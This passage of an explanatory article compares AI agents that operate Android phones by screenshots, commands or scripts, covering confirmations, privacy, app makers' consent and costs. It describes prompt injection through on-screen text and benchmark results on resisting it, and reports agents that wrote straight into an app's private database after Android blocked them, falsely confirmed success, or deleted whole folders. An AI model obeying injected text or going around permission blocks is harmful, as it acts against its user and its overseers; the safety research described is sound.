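    continue only if the user approves and the screen hasn't changed
```

The details in the approval request should come from the app itself, because the agent's own summary may repeat its mistake. For example, the agent may ask the user to approve one coffee when the cart holds five items. The last line matters because the price can change while the user is deciding.

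The harness may still fail to recognise a payment button that has only an icon. Requiring the owner's fingerprint or bank approval for every purchase adds a second barrier, so a mistaken tap can't buy anything.

When a task requires a password or card number, the agent should hand control to the user instead of asking for confirmation. A password typed into the chat becomes part of the prompt and may be kept in the stored history. Google tells users to take control and type such details directly into the app. Developers of similar features should also stop taking screenshots while the user types, and resume only after the sensitive page has closed.

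Takeover doesn't seem to work the same way on every phone. Singh wrote that a user can take over from the preview window on the Pixel 10. But 林 reports that, according to Google's help page on 28 November, the Pixel 10 didn't yet support this and users could only stop the task. A user who stops a task should check the app's cart and order history before trying again, because the agent may already have acted.

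### Where the screenshots go

The app runs on the phone, but Google processes the virtual screen in the cloud, according to Li. That screen excludes other apps but still includes whatever the chosen app shows, which in a delivery app could be a home address, past orders and the last digits of a card.

Google (2026) says in its privacy guidance that the screenshots can include anything visible in the app. If the user has left the Keep activity setting on, trained reviewers look at screenshots, which Google also uses to improve its services. Google advises against using the feature for tasks involving sensitive information.

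According to the technology site Notebookcheck, Google deletes Gemini conversations after 18 months by default, and users can choose 3 or 36 months instead. When the Keep activity setting is off, Google still holds conversations for 72 hours. It can keep conversations that reviewers have seen for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original.

Running the model on the phone would avoid sending screenshots to a server, but the agent would be slower and less accurate, as described earlier. A developer who uses an online model can still limit what it receives, for example by covering known fields such as card numbers before the harness sends the screenshot. Covering too much can prevent the agent from doing its task. If the delivery address is covered, for example, the agent can't check it.

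### What the phone records

While Gemini works, a notification chip that the user can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen, according to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*. Google also plans to show in Android's Privacy Dashboard which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* (2026) reported the plan in May, when the plan had no release date. An August test version of Android had a page for listing agents, but Android Authority found the fuller dashboard was still missing.

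A record that Gemini used Zomato at 7:00 PM would reveal an unexpected session, but not whether Gemini or the user changed the address. To determine that, a developer needs a log of the user's request, each action, each confirmation and each time control passed between the user and the agent. Saving every screenshot would make mistakes easier to diagnose, but it would also create a second store of private information. A reasonable compromise is to keep a text log and save screenshots only when a task fails, then delete them after a short time.

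### Whether the app maker agrees

The user's permission doesn't settle whether the company behind an app wants an agent to operate it. Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* offers companies three routes:

| Route | What the company does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| AppFunctions | Offers chosen functions to agents on the phone | The app maker |
| Remote MCP server | Offers chosen functions through its online service | The app maker |
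| Computer Control | Nothing; the agent uses the ordinary screens | The preloaded assistant |

Computer Control lets an assistant support many apps quickly, because developers don't have to change any code. It also gives developers less control over what the assistant does in their apps. A restaurant app using AppFunctions could let an agent read the menu but not place an order, whereas under Computer Control the assistant works out how to use whatever is on the screen.

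Companies disagree about whether to allow agents. *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (Grush, 2026) contrasts Walmart, which has opened a gateway for them, with Amazon, which has declined to open one. A shop might welcome the extra orders but worry about fraud, refunds for mistaken purchases, and customers who never see its advertisements or recommendations.

In December 2025, the Chinese company ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant had system-level access and could work across apps by reading the screen and sending taps, without a separate agreement with each app's maker.

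Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out or blocking them. Other large apps, including Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay, also restricted the assistant. ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat, then limited its use in financial apps and some games, and for collecting rewards that apps give active users.

ByteDance argued that the assistant acted only with the user's authorisation and left sensitive steps such as payment to the user. Tencent said it had taken no special action against the phone and the assistant might have triggered existing security measures. That is plausible, since apps can't easily distinguish a helpful agent's automated taps from those of software that hijacks accounts. But Tencent and Alibaba may also have commercial reasons to resist the assistant, because they compete with ByteDance in AI and an assistant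 that chooses between shops could take over part of their relationship with customers.

A list of permitted apps avoids some of these conflicts by keeping the agent out of apps where it isn't welcome. It also lets the company that controls it decide which shops an assistant can use.

### Letting outside agents in

Only preloaded assistants can use Computer Control, but Google has also released ARTEMIS, a September 2026 project that lets outside agents operate a real Android phone (Legouge, 2026, *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu*). Agents such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw control the phone through MCP, the standard for connecting models to external tools.

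The standard doesn't decide which apps the agent may open or when the user must confirm. Anyone who connects an outside agent to a phone should find out which part of the system makes those decisions. The safest way to start is on a spare phone with test accounts and no saved cards.

Other consumer agents, such as Claude Duet and Meta's Muse, run on virtual machines instead of the user's phone, as Grush explains. Duet can therefore keep working when the phone is off. It can't change the phone's settings, but it still needs access to the user's online accounts, and it asks before it sends a message or signs a document. Moving an agent off the phone limits what it can do to the device but doesn't remove the need for confirmations.

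### When text on the screen misleads the agent

An ordinary pop-up can distract an agent by accident. Someone can also write text to make an agent do something its user didn't request, which is called prompt injection. The text might be in a message, product review, web page or document.

An agent is vulnerable because it needs some of the text on the screen to do its job, such as the label on a button or the address in a message, but should treat other text only as information, even if that text is phrased as an order. The model receives all of it in the same screenshot, and nothing in the pixels reliably separates the app's own labels from a stranger's words. The harness can include a rule in the prompt that only the user gives instructions, but the model still has to apply it correctly on every screen.

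Google warns that an agent misled in this way might place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages through an app. The signature check can't prevent this, because a genuine messaging app will display a hostile message like any other.

*MobileSafetyBench*, by Lee, Hahm and colleagues, tests phone agents for this and other risks on emulated Android phones with apps for messaging, banking and other everyday tasks. Some tasks are harmful requests from the user, some have harmful side effects, and some put misleading instructions in the content the agent reads. The benchmark measures both whether the agent completes its goal and whether it prevents harm, since an agent that refused everything would be safe but useless.

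Agents built on the leading models of the time often failed to prevent harm. Prompting the model to consider safety before acting made the agents safer, but not reliable. Agents can recognise danger more easily when asked about it than when they have to check for it unprompted during a task.

Training can reduce the risk further. In adversarial training, developers show the model screens that contain planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. The training examples also need to include harmless instructions, because an agent that ignored every instruction on the screen couldn't follow "Enter your postcode to continue".

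Anthropic's tests of browser agents show roughly what such measures achieve. In August 2025, attacks on its Chrome agent succeeded in 23.6% of test cases without added safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November, after training against planted instructions and improving its detection of attacks, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 against an attacker who could adapt. The tests differed, so the drop from 11.2% to 1% doesn't measure the effect of training alone. Both used web pages rather than phone apps, and newer models may do better. A rate of 1% is still too high for an agent that reads messages from strangers all day and can spend money without asking.

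Requiring the user to confirm an action limits the damage if text on the screen misleads the model, provided the harness controls when confirmation is required. If the model controls this, the same text that changes its goal might also cause it to skip confirmation. The user must also see the real recipient and amount, because a misledagent may describe a harmful action as routine.

Restricting an agent's access helps even when neither the model nor the user notices an attack. An agent ordering dinner rarely needs any app except the food app. If it can't use other apps, it can't forward the user's email, and if it has no saved card, it can't pay. A request such as "deal with my messages" is harder to protect, because the agent has to read messages from strangers and be able to reply.

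## When to use a script, a screenshot agent or a command line

Someone who has an agent set the same alarm every evening pays for a model to work out the same taps each time. A script could repeat those taps at almost no cost until the app changed. A command-line agent is a model that writes ADB commands and reads the text they return instead of using the screen, so it can delete a file or look up a setting without opening an app.

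| | Selector script | Screenshot agent | Command-line agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Somebody writes and tests every step | One harness for all tasks, and an instruction for each | The same, plus ADB access and sometimes full control of the phone |
| Upkeep when the app changes | Somebody repairs the script | Often none, though the agent may do worse on the new layout | None for a new layout, but a new data format may confuse the agent |
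| Price of a run | Almost nothing | From cents to a dollar or more | About 1 to 55 cents in one test |
| Time for a run | Seconds | Half a minute to several minutes | Depends on the number of commands, often 7 to 15 |
| Repeatability | The same steps every time | Steps and results vary | Steps and results vary |
| Reach | One task in one app | Almost any app a person can operate | Files, settings and any data the shell can read |
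| How a failure shows | Usually an error that points to a line | Often a false report of success | Often a change in a place the app never reads |

### How often scripts break

The measurements of script breakage here are old and come from software testing. *Scripted GUI Testing of Android Apps* (2017) examined open-source projects on GitHub. In projects with interface tests, 5% to 10% of the lines developers modified were in tests. On average, 60% of those test edits were repairs after small interface changes that did not affect what the app did. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 3% to 6% of all modified lines were repairs to keep the tests running. According to *Continuous, Evolutionary and Large-Scale* (2018), no tool could yet update such scripts automatically, so developers had to repair them by hand.

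*Fragility of Layout-Based and Visual GUI Test Scripts* (2019) followed one app through its releases and found that each release broke 3% to 4% of the tests. Over the whole period, 20% of the tests that found elements by their attributes and 30% of the visual tests needed at least one change. The visual tests searched the screen for a stored picture of a button, so a redesigned icon could break them. A multimodal model has a better chance of recognising the new icon.

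At 3.5% per release, a script for an app that updates every two weeks would break about once a year (26 × 0.035 = 0.91). This estimate is rough because it comes from a single app. It may also be too low for someone who scripts another company's app, because they get no warning of a redesign.

### Coding agents that never see the screen

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, tested whether command-line agents could do the work of screenshot agents. Several of them also ran the reinforcement learning experiments on new apps described earlier. They used three existing coding agents, Claude Code, Terminus-2 and mini-swe-agent, without training them on phones. The agents received only text from the terminal and could not take screenshots, read the element tree or send taps.

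One task was to delete a video called `backup_funny_zebra.mp4`. The screenshot agent took seven steps through the Files app. The command-line agent needed three, which amount to this:

```
adb shell ls /sdcard/Movies
adb shell rm /sdcard/Movies/backup_funny_zebra.mp4
adb shell ls /sdcard/Movies
```

A long prompt told the agents to find the relevant data, inspect it, make the change and check it. It also gave general advice about Android, such as restarting an app after editing its database so that the app reads the new data. The agents also had four simple tools for database queries and files on AndroidWorld, and twelve on MobileWorld.

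The researchers ran every agent three times on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and on 117 MobileWorld tasks that don't require asking the user a question or using outside tools.

| Agent | Input | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminal text | 71.8% | 51.9% |
| mini-swe-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal text | 70.7% | 43.6% |
| Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | Terminal text | 63.2% | 36.2% |
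| Terminus-2 with MiniMax M2.7 | Terminal text | 55.2% | 16.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Screenshots | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| MAI-UI-8B | Screenshots | 68.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screenshots | 57.8% | 13.3% |

The best command-line agent beat the best screenshot agent by about three tasks on AndroidWorld and ten on MobileWorld. Both gaps are smaller than the 12-point margin worked out earlier for comparing two agents on a test of this size. Even without seeing the screen, agents designed for programming did about as well as models trained to operate phones.

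This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, though, because the models differ so much. The screenshot agents ran on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the best command-line agents used leading commercial models. In a fairer comparison using the same model, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.4% from screenshots on MobileWorld's public leaderboard and 51.9% with commands in this test. The harnesses were different and the gap is only about five tasks, but these scores are not evidence that commands are better for ordinary phone tasks.

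Agents that used the command line were cheap to run. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 cost $64.21 on AndroidWorld, or about 55 cents per task if that covers one pass through the benchmark. On the same assumption, mini-swe-agent with Sonnet 4.6 cost about 8 cents per task and did almost as well. Minitap cost $1.07 per task but completed every task.

### Tasks that commands can't do

To find the upper limit of what commands can do, Gu and colleagues had a coding agent and human reviewers look for a working series of commands for each task. Three outside professionals then checked every solution and confirmed that commands could complete 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks (88.8%) and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks (86.3%).

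Of the 13 AndroidWorld tasks without a solution, five require the agent to read information in a picture, a video or a web page, such as the amounts on a photographed receipt. The others involve taking a photo or video, recording sound, drawing, navigating a maze in the browser, and entering a time in the timer without starting it. The 16 MobileWorld tasks without a solution include picking out a photo of a tiger, finding a walking time that appears only inside Google Maps, and reading the total in a shopping cart.

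Judging by its scores, GUI-Owl completed about half of the 13 AndroidWorld tasks and three quarters of the 16 MobileWorld tasks. Newer screenshot agents have scored higher on AndroidWorld than a text-only command-line agent could even if it never made a mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 90.5% in the comparison by He and colleagues. The command-line agent's limit comes partly from the test's rules, however. A coding agent able to open image files could read a receipt without using the phone's screen.

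### Forty-five tasks that suit commands

The researchers also built a set of 45 tasks that are awkward to do by touch. All attempts had a limit of 50 steps.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Example | Screenshot agents | Command-line agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing many items | 10 | Delete every .apk file in Downloads | 33.3–56.7% | 73.3–76.7% |
| Filtering | 10 | List expenses above the average | 20.0–40.0% | 56.7–86.7% |
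| Totals and rankings | 10 | Find the top three expense categories this month | 10.0–43.3% | 80.0–83.3% |
| Combining apps | 9 | Find out who texted during yesterday's meetings | 0.0–11.1% | 25.9–48.1% |
| Hidden device state | 6 | List the apps that may use the phone's location | 16.7% | 44.4–55.6% |
| All | 45 | | 22.2–33.3% | 60.7–68.9% |

A screenshot agent has to scroll through a year of expenses and add them up from memory, while a database query returns the total in one step. Even MiniMax M2.7, which trailed GUI-Owl on both ordinary benchmarks, completed 66.7% of these tasks.

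But Gu and colleagues chose the tasks to show this advantage. A language model wrote 56 candidates, and three people kept the 45 that sounded like real requests. The team confirmed that commands could complete all 45, but doesn't report checking whether a person could complete them by touch. The results show that useful tasks of this kind exist, but not how often people want them done.

The scoring of questions also seems lenient. For a request such as listing the expenses above the average, the verifier checks that the answer includes every correct name but doesn't check for wrong ones, so an agent that listed every expense would pass. Listing them all is much easier with a database query than by scrolling, although there is no evidence that the command-line agents did this.

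### What carries over to an ordinary phone

The biggest reservation is how much the commands could access. The MobileWorld prompt described the emulated phone as "pre-rooted", which means the agents had administrator rights over the whole system and could read any app's files. In one recorded AndroidWorld run, an agent had to add recipes to an app. Android blocked its first attempt to act with the app's own permissions, so the agent inserted the recipes directly into the app's private database.

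An ordinary phone would normally block this. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Android runs each app with its own restricted privileges, so one app can't read another's data by default. Even with ADB, a developer can't read an app's data directly on a retail phone without root access, according to Chromium's *Android Debugging Instructions*. The `run-as` command gets around this restriction, but only for apps built with debugging enabled, which apps downloaded from a store rarely are.

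On MobileWorld, the agents could also run commands on the apps' servers and query the databases there. A phone's owner has no such access to Slack or Amazon, so MobileWorld's 51.9% is a poor guide to what commands could do with commercial apps.

Without root access, commands can still usually manage files in shared folders, read the battery temperature and list each app's permissions. ADB can also query many of Android's content providers, which share data such as contacts with other programs. Judging by the published task list, about 20 of the 45 special tasks depend on apps that keep their records in private storage, such as Pro Expense and OpenTracks. The other 25 or so look possible on an ordinary phone, but the researchers didn't repeat the test on one.

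Root access would make the rest available, but it also removes protections that banking apps and other software rely on. Gu and colleagues warn that even without root access, a command-line agent can read personal data without triggering the permission prompts an ordinary app would. If the model runs online, whatever the agent reads goes to the model's provider.

### How commands fail

Command-line agents also make different mistakes from screenshot agents. In about 21% of their classified failures on AndroidWorld, they stored data somewhere the app doesn't read. One agent added text messages to Android's standard message database, but the messaging app kept its own. Some agents then checked their work by rereading the same place they had written to, which confirmed the change. Among screenshot agents, the most common mistake was repeating one action until they ran out of steps (27%).

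A mistaken command can destroy data immediately, while a stuck screenshot agent wastes time and money. In a few failures (0.8%), an agent erased an entire folder or all of an app's data when the task was to delete one item. The `rm` command deletes files without showing a confirmation dialog or moving them to a recycle bin. A harness should therefore require approval for commands that delete data, and should check the result in the app itself.

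Punctuation can also break commands. In one run, GPT-5.3 Codex wasted several steps because of the apostrophe in "Cafe L'amour". The four tools handle such characters automatically. They raised that model's AndroidWorld score by 12 to 14 points but barely changed the other models' scores.

### Planning once instead of at every step

A screenshot agent's successful run contains most of a script. But replaying the exact taps is fragile, as D'Oro and colleagues found when the apps' data and opening screens varied. A more flexible approach is to save what the agent has learned about the app and have a model write a new program for each task.

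Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *ActionEngine*, did this for web applications:

1. One agent explores the application and maps its pages, the operations each page offers, and where each operation leads.
2. For each task, a model writes a complete program from that map, usually in a single call.
3. Ordinary code runs the program without asking the model what to do next.
4. If a step fails, a model inspects the current page, repairs the step and updates the map for later tasks.

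The map stores how to read a list of forum posts, for example, but not the posts, so it stays valid as the content changes. The researchers compared ActionEngine with two agents that decide one step at a time. All three used Claude Opus 4.6, and the comparison covered 655 tasks.

| Agent | Success rate | Average time | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActionEngine | 91.2% | 27 seconds | $0.05 |
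| Claude Code | 82.7% | 87 seconds | $0.40 |
| AgentOccam | 56.8% | 787 seconds | $0.34 |

Exploring an application took from 36 minutes to over four hours and cost $11.60 to $37.20. Zhong and colleagues calculate that the savings over Claude Code repay this after 39 to 101 tasks. Their calculation leaves out a warm-up in which the agent practised on one task of each type in the benchmark and repaired its map. Without the warm-up, ActionEngine completed 73.1% of the tasks, fewer than Claude Code, so the break-even point is later than published.

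Planning every step beforehand also works badly when the next step depends on what a search returns. In about 22 of ActionEngine's remaining failures, the program had set its search terms in advance and couldn't try others when the results were poor.

*GraphPilot* (Yu, Luo and Chen, 2026) applied a similar idea to phones. When asked to start a stopwatch, the model receives a map of the clock app and plans both taps at once, one to open the Stopwatch page and one on Start. Across 158 tasks in 13 apps, GraphPilot averaged 1.03 model calls per task, compared with 4.54 for two older agents. It also cut the time spent waiting for the model by at least two thirds.

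GraphPilot's plans matched the recorded solution in 74.1% of tasks, against 65.2% for the better of the older agents. Comparing plans with a recording doesn't show how well they work when a pop-up appears or a page loads slowly. The system reads interface text instead of screenshots, and it can only tap and type. It also needs a complete map, and its score fell by 13.3 points when the researchers removed the information about which button leads to which page.

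Tian, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentProg*, keep the model in charge of every step but give it a program in plain language to follow. For a to-do list, it might look like this:

```
open the note "todo_list.md"
record its items as {task_list}
for each {task_item} in {task_list}:
    complete {task_item}
```

AgentProg follows a program with instructions such as "complete {task_item}". This instruction doesn't refer to a specific button, so it stays valid when the layout changes. The program is mainly meant to keep the agent from losing its place or forgetting an item. AgentProg completed 68.4% of 19 long tasks, compared with 36.8% for the best of the other agents tested. The program doesn't reduce the number of model calls, because the model still has to interpret each line on the current screen.

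For a chore on an ordinary phone, a developer can combine a script with an agent more simply:

```
for each step in the script:
    if the expected element is on the screen: use it
    otherwise: ask the agent to complete this step
               save its repair for a person to review
check the final result
```

On most days, this costs no more than a script, because the model is needed only when something has changed. The saved repair then shows the developer what to update. The script still needs a good check at the end, because an element can still be present but do something different.

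### When the app offers a direct route

Before building any of this, it is worth checking whether the app accepts the request directly. The alarm that took an agent nine steps earlier can be a single command on a phone whose clock app supports Android's standard alarm request:

```
adb shell am start -a android.intent.action.SET_ALARM \
  --ei android.intent.extra.alarm.HOUR 18 \
  --ei android.intent.extra.alarm.MINUTES 0 \
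  --ez android.intent.extra.alarm.SKIP_UI true
```

The command specifies the hour and minutes and includes a request to skip the app's confirmation screen. It doesn't refer to any buttons, so a redesign of the clock app doesn't affect it.

AppFunctions, which lets companies offer chosen functions to agents, extends this idea beyond Android's standard requests. According to Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, an app adds its functions to a registry in Android, where assistants can find and call them. The app's maker keeps each function working when the screens change. An assistant needs a special permission to call them.

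Few people can rely on AppFunctions yet. The Android Developers Blog (2026) introduced it in February as an early beta. In May, only trusted testers could use it with Gemini, according to Android Developers' *AppFunctions の概要*. Android Developers also calls the feature experimental and says only a limited number of apps and assistants have full access. Developers can run `adb shell cmd app_function list-app-functions` to see which functions the apps on a phone have registered.

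### A break-even sum

If there is no direct route, the choice between a script and an agent depends largely on how often the task runs. The example below compares their costs over one year.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's price per run | $1.07 | Minitap's average on AndroidWorld |
| Chance that a release breaks the script | 3.5% | Middle of the range in the 2019 study |
| App releases per year | 26 | Assumed |
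| Time to write the script | 2 hours | Assumed |
| Time to repair it | 1 hour | Assumed |
| Time to write and test the agent's instruction | 30 minutes | Assumed |
| Price of a person's time | $60 an hour | Assumed |
| Runs that fail | 5% for the agent, 2% for the script | Assumed |
| Cost of putting a failed run right | $5 | Assumed |

For n runs in the year:

script = 120 + (26 × 0.035 × 60) + (0.02 × 5)n = 174.60 + 0.10n

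agent = 30 + (1.07 + 0.05 × 5)n = 30 + 1.32n

The two are equal when:

n = (174.60 − 30) / (1.32 − 0.10) ≈ 119

The script is therefore cheaper for a task that runs more often than about once every three days. A weekly task would cost about $180 with the script and $99 with the agent, while a daily one would cost about $211 with the script and $512 with the agent. In the second year, the script is already written, so it becomes cheaper than the agent after 45 runs.

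The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Runs needed in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| The agent costs 10 cents a run | 579 |
| One release in five breaks the script | 330 |
| A failed run costs $50 | 57 |
| A coding model cuts writing to 30 minutes and repairs to 15 | 12 |

The last row excludes the coding model's fee, which should be small for a short script. Coding models therefore strengthen the case for scripts even as screenshot agents improve, though falling agent prices and frequent app changes weaken it.

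The sum also holds only if the task stays the same. A script that orders one particular meal fails when the restaurant runs out of it, while an agent can look for a substitute or ask the user. For a new chore, a sensible approach is to let an agent do it for a few weeks and keep the logs. If the steps hardly vary, a developer can turn them into a script. If they vary every time, the agent is probably worth its price.
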